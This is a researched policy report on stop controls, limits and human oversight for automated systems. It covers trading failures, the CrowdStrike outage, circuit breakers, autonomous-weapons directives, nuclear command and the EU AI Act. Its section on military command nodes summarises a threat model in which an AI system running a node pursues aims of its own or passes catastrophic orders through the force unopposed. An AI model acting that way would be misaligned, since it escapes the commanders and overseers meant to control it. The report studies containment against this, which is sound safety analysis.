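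The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the program that sent the orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew evenly, they passed $2 million in the first second. Knight lost about 7% of their value, and at that rate, stopping at $2 million would have limited the loss to roughly $140,000. The account also held other positions, and Knight might have needed a higher limit to avoid blocking normal business, but even a $200 million limit would have kept the loss to about $14 million.

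Other controls had gaps too. A price limit did not cover orders customers had sent before the market opened, which included all 212. The main risk-monitoring tool depended on people watching it. It didn't display the limits, so they had to know them already, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the growing positions at the opening but could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had a system that shut down certain strategies when they lost too much.

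Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians tried to diagnose the problem while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run Power Peg too. A stop control is most useful when the person using it doesn't have to understand the fault. Anyone at Knight could have seen that the company was buying billions of dollars' worth of shares for no reason, which was enough to justify disconnecting the router.

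Knight had released the new code in stages, a few servers at a time, from July 27. But the orders that used it did not arrive until August 1, when the New York Stock Exchange programme it was written for began, so the staged release gave Knight little chance to discover what the eighth server would do with a real order.

The SEC also criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to earlier mistakes. In October 2011, one of its trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by generating prices from test data. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders for different reasons. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

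Investigators can always find a check that would have caught a particular mistake, and a second technician would probably have caught this one. A working position limit is a better safeguard because it would have stopped the trading whatever the cause.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that detects and blocks attacks automatically. The Windows version runs deep inside the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company frequently sends customers files of new detection rules to keep up with new kinds of attack. On July 19, 2024, one of these files made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

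CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been present since February. CrowdStrike had defined a type of rule with 21 input fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first, because every rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never looked for a value there. When one of the new rules required a particular value in that field, the software tried to read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

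Several checks failed for related reasons. The 12 automated test cases all accepted any value in the 21st field, as the early rules had. The program that approved new rules was written to expect 21 values from the software, so it found no error. The rule type looked safe because earlier releases had worked, but none of them had used the missing value.

CrowdStrike tested new versions of its software extensively, including through Microsoft's certification, but it treated the rule files as configuration data and did not release them in stages. This was understandable because the files were meant for responding quickly to new threats, but a small data file could crash a computer just as a faulty program could.

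Some of CrowdStrike's changes prevent the same fault from recurring. The software now checks the length of the list before reading from it, and the tests cover specific values in every field. Other changes limit the harm from unforeseen faults. New rules go first to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, with time before each expansion to watch for crashes or a surge of false alarms. The company can withdraw a rule that causes trouble, and customers can choose when and where to install new ones.

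If the first group had contained 0.1% of the affected computers, about 8,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. Even a short first stage would have revealed the fault, because computers crashed the next time Windows sent the software a particular kind of notification.

Staged release delays the response to real attacks. With three groups and an hour between them, the last computers are protected two hours after the first, and a fast-spreading attack could reach them before then. The company could allow an emergency release that skips the stages, but people writing rules in a hurry are more likely to make mistakes. Shortening each stage to a few minutes might be a better compromise, and would still have revealed a fault like this one.

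Some faults take much longer to appear. The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026) attributes a November 2026 failure of Microsoft 365, the office software service, partly to a bug dating from July. Few companies would extend a staged release over four months. Withdrawing a bad update helps only if the affected computers can still receive the correction, which is difficult for a computer that crashes whenever it starts. Ten days after CrowdStrike's faulty file went out, the number of the company's Windows installations online was back to about 99% of its earlier level.

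The company could at least find out what had happened, because Windows had saved part of its memory at the moment of the crash, including the address that the software tried to read. An automatic system that acts on the outside world similarly needs to record its inputs just before it acts and store them where the action can't destroy them.

### China's circuit breaker

A limit can also fail by changing how people behave. At the start of 2016, China introduced a stock market circuit breaker. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies rose or fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if the index moved by 7% (Bank of Finland Institute for Emerging Economies [BOFIT], 2016).

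On January 4, the first trading day of 2016, the index had fallen 5% by 1:13 p.m. When trading resumed after the pause, the fall reached 7% in less than six minutes (Xu, 2016, *A股熔断 三大信号牵动后市*). The regulator defended the rule the next day, saying that the pause had given investors some time to cool off and that the market needed time to adapt (Science and Technology Daily, 2016, *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制*).

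On January 7, the first halt came within 15 minutes of the opening. According to Tang (2016), the index reached the 7% limit two minutes after trading resumed. Trading in Shanghai ended for the day at 9:58 a.m., according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016). The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four trading days.

The halts also came slightly late because calculating the index and stopping the trading systems took time. Tang reports that the index was down 5.38% at the first halt on January 7 and 7.21% at the second. If a limit must not be exceeded, the owner has to set the trigger below it to allow for such delays.

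The regulator said that the circuit breaker had not been the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good (quoted in Fortune, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016). Investors had other reasons to sell, including a fall in the currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders (Kohlmann, *China's regulators change rules*, 2016). Prices might therefore have fallen a long way without the rule, but it is harder to tell whether the rule made them fall faster.

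### Does an approaching halt hasten selling?

Economists call this possibility the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a mathematical model of a market. During a halt, investors can't sell, whatever news arrives. As a halt becomes more likely, they become less willing to hold shares, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. That fall brings the market closer to the halt, which gives the remaining investors more reason to sell.

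Chen and colleagues also examined trading in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. According to Vereckey's summary in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, trading increased and large falls became more likely as the market approached a threshold. Prices also became more volatile, and volatility rose faster close to the threshold. This fits the model, but bad news also brings a market closer to its threshold and makes prices jump, so we cannot tell from this pattern alone how much the circuit breaker contributed.

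The American halts of March 2020 provide contrary evidence. As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, and each fall triggered a 15-minute halt in trading. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by American exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator with advice from trading firms, found no evidence of a magnet effect at the 7% and 13% thresholds. The index fell further after all four halts, to between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close, but never reached 13%. On another day it fell 6.07% and then turned back. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which would close the market for the day, because the index has never come close enough to it to provide data.

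WFE, the trade body for stock exchanges, also found that traders tended to hold back just before the March halts, and that prices stabilised afterwards. Both studies come from organisations with an interest in the rule. More importantly, three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second, so traders had little time to see a halt approaching and rush to sell.

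Studies of China disagree as well:

- Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to higher volatility.
- *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% thresholds.
- *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that hit their individual price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling grew six-fold when the whole market was within 3% of a halt.
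- *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) examined limits on individual shares from 2000 to 2011 and found the opposite of a magnet effect as prices approached them.

Price limits on individual shares may frighten investors less than a halt to all trading, because investors can still trade at the limit price, though they may not find a buyer. The length of a halt probably matters too. Sellers have little to fear from a five-second pause, like the one in American futures in 2010, but if they expect the market to close until the next day, they have a good reason to sell before it does.

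China's design had an American precedent. On October 27, 1997, a fall of about 4.5% stopped trading in the United States for 30 minutes. Prices kept falling when trading resumed, and the market closed for the day when the fall reached about 7%. According to the MWCB Working Group, most people concluded that the thresholds were too low and too close together, which may have encouraged selling after the first halt. The exchanges had also fixed the thresholds in points, so each became a smaller percentage fall as share prices rose. In 1998 they raised the first threshold to 10%, so the circuit breaker did not halt trading in the crash of May 2010, when the main index fell about 9%.

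Thresholds also have to suit the market's volatility. Kohlmann cites an estimate that China's rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the last three months of 2015. The S&P 500 fell 7% within a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. China's first threshold was lower and applied to rises too, but the difference is still very large. Chen told Vereckey that regulators should set wider thresholds in more volatile markets and look for direct signs that trading has broken down, instead of relying on prices alone.

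The magnet effect is therefore plausible but not established as a general rule, and the evidence for it is strongest when prices are close to triggering a long halt. Other automatic limits could have a similar problem. For example, a commander who knows that authority for automatic fire expires in ten minutes is under pressure to use it before then.

A circuit breaker can also fail if its input is wrong. The American one depends on the S&P 500, which one company calculates at three data centres. The Working Group called this a single point of failure because no separate organisation calculated the index as a backup. The company said it intended to arrange such a backup.

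### Limiting what one command node can reach

A wrong order in a large automated force could do far more damage than a wrong action by one weapon. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, Forethought, October 2026) describes an army as a network of nodes. Each node receives an order, breaks it into smaller orders, and passes those down. When the nodes are people, some may question, delay or refuse an order that makes no sense or is clearly illegal. If obedient machines replace them, a bad order can travel through the whole network unopposed.

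Torges considers three ways this could happen. A foreign enemy could hack a node, an insider could use one to stage a coup, or the AI system running a node could make a catastrophic mistake or pursue aims of its own. The danger grows as fewer nodes control a decisive share of the force.

He takes three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command. The first makes sure that orders are genuine, for example through cryptographic codes. The second checks the orders themselves, by requiring more than one party to agree before the force is committed or by letting lower nodes refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. The third, containment, assumes that a node has already been lost and limits how much of the force it can reach. It also requires that nodes do not all share the same weakness.

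Suppose an army has 10,000 drones, and each command node has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. The army can put all the drones under one node or give 20 nodes 500 drones each. In the last row of the table, half of each node's risk comes from a weakness that all 20 share.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing control of any drones | Chance of losing control of all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One node | 1% | 1% |
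| 20 independent nodes | 18% | Almost zero |
| 20 nodes with a shared weakness | 10% | 0.5% |

The average loss is about 100 drones a year in every row. Dividing the force makes small losses more common and a total loss less likely, which is worthwhile if the country can survive 500 rogue drones. A shared weakness removes much of this benefit. Small Wars Journal makes a similar point by contrasting the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 with a future force in which a fault would appear in every node running the same AI model. Patriot batteries also shared software, but each had its own crew.

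Containment has military drawbacks. Twenty separate groups are harder to coordinate than one, and using different software in each is expensive. If a node fails, an army may also want a neighbouring node to take over its drones, but an attacker could use the same route to take control of them. To prevent this, the drones themselves would have to reject orders from outside their group unless a separate authority had approved the transfer.

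Containment also wouldn't help much if one commander could still order all 20 nodes to act. Preventing that requires a check on commanders' orders, which Torges expects commanders to resist because it restricts them. They have more reason to accept containment, since it protects their control from hackers and faulty machines.

### When the action cannot be undone

Most of these limits work by stopping a series of actions early, so they do much less when the first action is the disaster. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy at West Point, describes a gap between a commander's authority and what an autonomous system does in the seconds before anyone can intervene. If the hypothetical air-defence battery shoots down an airliner with 150 people on board in those seconds, a cap of one shot an hour won't save them, though it will stop the battery from firing at another airliner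 within the hour.

Limiting the scope of automatic responses can still help. When the battery had no time to check, it had to be at least 89% sure that its target was a missile, because shooting down a missile would save 18 people on average, but shooting down an airliner would kill 150. Suppose the army allows automatic fire only in a zone closed to civilian flights, where any stray aircraft would be a light plane with two people on board. The battery would then need to be only 10% sure. If one stray aircraft in a hundred is an airliner, the threshold rises to about 16%, still far below 89%. Restricting the zone helps more than any improvement in the radar could, but only while airlines know about the zone and the battery knows where it is.

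Delay can also limit the damage, and some of the delay can come after launch. If the crew can destroy an interceptor in flight, they have a few more seconds to recognise a mistake. An Army board thought that a Patriot director had enough evidence to do this in 2003, but the extra time would help only if the crew were already looking for such evidence.

Neither measure does enough for nuclear retaliation. A launched missile can't be called back, and limiting a faulty node to 1% of an arsenal of 1,500 warheads would still let it launch 15. Even a limit of one warhead would not cap the harm, because it would not restrict how the other country responded. Delay is valuable, but if it were long enough for leaders to investigate, there would be no reason to have a machine launch by itself.

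The remaining option is to refuse to delegate the decision. Retaliation might then come late or not at all, but a government can reduce that risk by protecting the people who decide, as O'Brien proposed.

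## What do laws and military rules require?

Owners can choose most of these limits themselves, but the law requires a few, depending on what the machine does. A firm that trades shares by computer in the European Union must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. No treaty sets a comparable rule for autonomous weapons in general, and the main American rule on them is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive.

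### The Pentagon's directive

That policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated. This includes weapons that a supervisor can stop, so the definition covers systems with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of the loop. The directive does not ban such weapons, although the Congressional Research Service notes that journalists have often reported that American policy does.

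The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. People can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, then letting it pick its targets without manual control.

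Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That can't be right if "in the loop" means approving each action, because the directive includes a procedure for authorizing weapons that fire without that approval.

The less famous requirements are more concrete, and several relate to failures described earlier. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request the operator's input. Displays must show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. The director who ordered Patriot launchers to get ready in 2003 needed this information. Testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after software changes.

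However, the directive sets no maximum false-alarm rate. The armed forces are to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and a senior official is to oversee the setting of thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive doesn't specify any thresholds. It also doesn't require anyone to show that a person would be too slow to confirm each shot. A weapon could therefore satisfy the directive without meeting two of the six conditions proposed earlier for letting a machine act alone.

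The directive also leaves out cyber operations, mines and anything that is not a weapon system. It would not cover an automatic cyber counterstrike like the one Edward Snowden described, or the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

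### The senior review and its exemption

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and before entering service. The first review covers the design and test plans, and the second covers the test results and training. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Under such a rule, reviewers might have caught the problem with Patriot, which reused logic from a system built for the edge of space but worked in much busier air.

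Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is or whether the reviewers have ever refused a weapon. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. Congress should know more, because the Pentagon has to send it a report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, but has to notify Congress.

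The most important exemption from the review is for urgent defence. A weapon qualifies if it meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can stop it.
- It selects and attacks objects, not people.
- It provides local defence against attacks that are "time-critical" or that come in numbers too large to handle one by one ("saturation").
- It protects a base with people in it, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people on board.

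A similar exemption covers weapons defending uncrewed vehicles. Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's rules on testing and human judgment.

The exemption is reasonable because a missile heading for a ship leaves little time for confirmation, and shooting at it usually endangers only the people under the debris. But some of the best evidence of deadly mistakes comes from weapons of this kind. Patriot would probably have qualified in 2003, because its crews meant to defend troops against missiles. The exemption requires the intended target to be an object, but that gives little protection when the computer labels a crewed aircraft as a missile, as happened with the British Tornado.

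The directive also counts a weapon as "supervised" only if its operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon whose first shot could destroy an airliner would not meet that definition if the operator had time to stop only the second. On a strict reading, many fast weapons would therefore need the senior review after all. Golden Dome's orbital interceptors probably would too, since defending a whole country is hard to describe as local defence.

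The Pentagon is pushing officials to act faster against drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a November 5 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The concern is understandable after the drone flights over Langley, where nobody had authority to act. But Vincent mentions no matching requirement to record approvals that lead to a wrong shot, and without one the Pentagon would learn about its failures to act but not its false alarms.

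### The update due in September 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and review it every year. No new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to what the armed forces must do.

The Pentagon could have changed the policy without publishing it. A 2023 law requires the secretary to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, so members might learn of a new version before the public does. The Pentagon also plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach its first operational stage on October 1, 2027, according to a November 30 memo described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

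NSPM-11 only outlines what the update should contain. The weapons must respect the chain of command, and military AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A person on the loop could do both without approving anything. The definition of robustness is more demanding because it requires a system to keep performing outside its intended operating conditions. No test can cover every such condition, so the update would need to specify how much evidence of robustness is enough.

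The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without federal approval. The Arms Control Association reports that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Commanders have good reason not to want a supplier to be able to switch off a weapon during a battle. But if suppliers can't impose limits, the Pentagon or Congress has to set them.

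Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could do more good by writing into law the human role in decisions about force.

### The Senate committee's draft

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would turn the Pentagon directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by rewriting a policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting the bill on June 10. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its attack. The weapon would also need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind its choice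 of targets.

The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be its most useful provision, because it would cover mistakes that did no harm, like Patriot's reported near misses in 1991.

Manual control is a weak safeguard unless the operator has been following events and has time to take over. If the weapon fails ten seconds before a missile arrives, handing it to someone who has been watching a quiet screen may have the same effect as switching it off. The draft also leaves the requirement for human judgment vague, as NOTUS notes, and includes nothing like the five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed.

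Enforcement would depend partly on the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to confirm that weapons work against a realistic enemy. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

These provisions are not binding yet. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it in the summer. The House and Senate have to agree on a single text before the president can sign it, and provisions often change or disappear at that stage. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the provisions are not an attempt to stop it.

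### Promises about nuclear weapons

The committee's draft would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to start a nuclear launch or detonation. Existing American law is weaker. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section sets no penalty for violating this policy, and it covers carrying out the decision more clearly than making it.

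A stronger restriction seems to have lapsed. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued guidance forbidding agencies to use AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The guidance accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, which NSPM-11 rescinded along with "associated guidance". The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, but it calls for a classified annex that might.

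On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together, but their statement was not a treaty, and it did not define human control or give either country a way to check the other's systems. An inspector could count missiles, but would need access to some of a country's most secret software to find out whether a machine could launch them.

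A UN General Assembly resolution in late 2025 addressed the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It urged nuclear-armed states to commit publicly to keeping these systems under human control. More than 100 countries voted for it, but the United States and Russia, whose commitments would matter most, voted against. The resolution is not binding, and opposing it does not mean favouring automatic launch.

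All these texts focus on the final decision, so they would still allow a machine to classify the attack and recommend a response. Officers' direct view of the sensors exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and a promise to preserve that view would probably be as valuable as one about human control.

Even under a ban on machine decisions, supporters of Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode could argue that it was allowed because the president had made the decision months earlier. A good ban would have to state that a person must decide after the warning arrives.

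### The talks in Geneva

Governments have been discussing new rules for autonomous weapons in general for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Its review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an "instrument". Governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

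The conference works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account from a treaty supporter's perspective. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, supporters first accepted a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, then an instrument with no fixed legal status. At about two in the morning, the text still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

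The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. Most participating governments disagreed. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. A few weeks earlier, 163 states had voted for a UN resolution on the subject, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate.

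Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as countries did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The new treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and those with the most advanced weapons might stay out.

### Limits on target, place and time

The Red Cross wants two outright bans. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes them as covering weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, the Red Cross has proposed the following limits since 2021:

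- **Target:** only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or missiles.
- **Place, time and scale:** a restricted area, a restricted period and a restricted number of strikes.
- **Situation:** only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision:** a person who can step in and switch the weapon off in time.

These proposals address the dangers more directly than the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does. Closing the zone to airliners made the hypothetical air-defence battery safer than a better radar could have. The American directive also requires a weapon to respect limits of time and place, but lets the commander decide how wide they should be. The Red Cross wants the law to restrict that choice.

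Governments have agreed on numerical limits for automatic weapons before. A 1907 Hague convention prohibited unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. Under a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance must destroy themselves within 30 days. It helps that an expert can take a mine apart and test its timer, but another country would find it much harder to check a limit written into a drone's software.

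### When does a person exercise judgment?

Defenders of the American approach hold that the main human judgment is the commander's decision to deploy the weapon. The commander knows what the weapon can detect, who is likely to be in the area and how long it will run, and has more time to think than an operator facing an incoming missile. The Congressional Research Service also cites a 2018 US government paper arguing that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If so, requiring a person to approve each strike could lead to more deaths.

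Critics reply that a general decision is not a judgment about the particular attack. The ICRC argues in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what they are targeting. Critics can also cite the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified. It requires attackers to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. That duty has little effect if nobody is watching and the machine cannot detect the error.

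A commander's decision to deploy a weapon is a weaker safeguard the more encounters it has to cover. Suppose a weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. A commander who switches it on for an hour beside a desert road, where 20 civilian vehicles might pass, accepts about a 2% chance of a wrong strike. If the commander leaves it on for three days in a town where it will encounter 10,000 civilian vehicles, it will probably make about ten wrong strikes. The commander exercises judgment both times, but in the second case cannot consider the particular vehicles the weapon will hit.

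The critics' remedy can also fail, as it did when the crew of the Vincennes made a decision about one particular aircraft and still got it wrong. The defenders are probably right that human judgment is better applied at the earlier decision when a ship's gun will fire at missiles for ten minutes over an empty sea. But the critics have the better argument about a weapon that searches a wide area for days, because there is usually time for the check they want.

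### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively while they are in use. These include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

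The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or reverse that output. They also need a stop button or similar way to halt the system in a safe state. Unusually for a law, the article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. However, the trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not do much to prevent the bias.

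The article goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This puts humans in the loop, but both may well make the same mistake if they see the same poor photograph beside the same high confidence score.

For other systems, Article 14 does not require approval of each action. Oversight must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, a standard about as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate". A controller on a gas network could therefore close a valve by itself if staff could monitor it and take over, which is sensible. But nobody can press a stop button in time to prevent an action that takes half a second, so for very fast systems most of the protection has to come from testing and built-in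 limits.

Companies do not have to comply with these duties until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Even then, the law will not cover many automatic responses, because it excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The boiler room's one-line rule would not count as AI, and most of the programs behind the cascades described earlier, which used fairly simple logic, would not either.

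### Rules for automated trading

Trading rules deal with automatic action more directly, and they apply whether or not the program uses AI. SEC Rule 15c3-5, the 2010 American rule on brokers' access to markets, requires automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed the broker's credit or capital limits, or if its price or size appears to be a mistake. The broker must generally have direct control over these safeguards, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

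Knight Capital was already subject to this rule when its program ran out of control in 2012, so having a rule was not enough.

The European rules, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, are more detailed. A trading firm must have all of the following:

1. Limits on the price, value and volume of each order, and on the number of messages the firm sends.
2. A cap on how many times a strategy can repeat. When the program reaches the cap, it must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
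3. Monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds of a problem.
4. A "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders.

The order of these safeguards matters because a program trading at Knight's pace could make about 7,500 trades before a five-second alert sounded, and cancelling the remaining orders would not undo them. The cap on repetition stops the program without an alert or human diagnosis, and the program stays stopped until a person restarts it.

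| Danger | Directive 3000.09 | Article 14 | EU trading rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine keeps repeating a mistake | It must stop or ask when it can't stay within the intended time and area | Stop button | Automatic shutdown after a set number of repetitions |
| People trust the machine too much | Training and clear displays | Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias | Limits that work without anyone noticing the fault |
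| Several machines set one another off | Tests for unexpected behaviour | No specific rule | Exchanges must be able to halt trading |

Regulators can require all this of trading firms partly because blocking an order does limited harm. A firm that stops trading by mistake loses some business, but an air-defence battery that stops firing because it has reached its cap may let the next missile through.

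A "kill switch" bill of July 2026 in the US House of Representatives would also make a stop control compulsory. Like the Senate committee's draft, it is a proposal. A switch would help most when a machine does its damage gradually and someone has clear authority to turn it off. A law that requires a switch should therefore also require the owner to decide beforehand who will use it and on what evidence.
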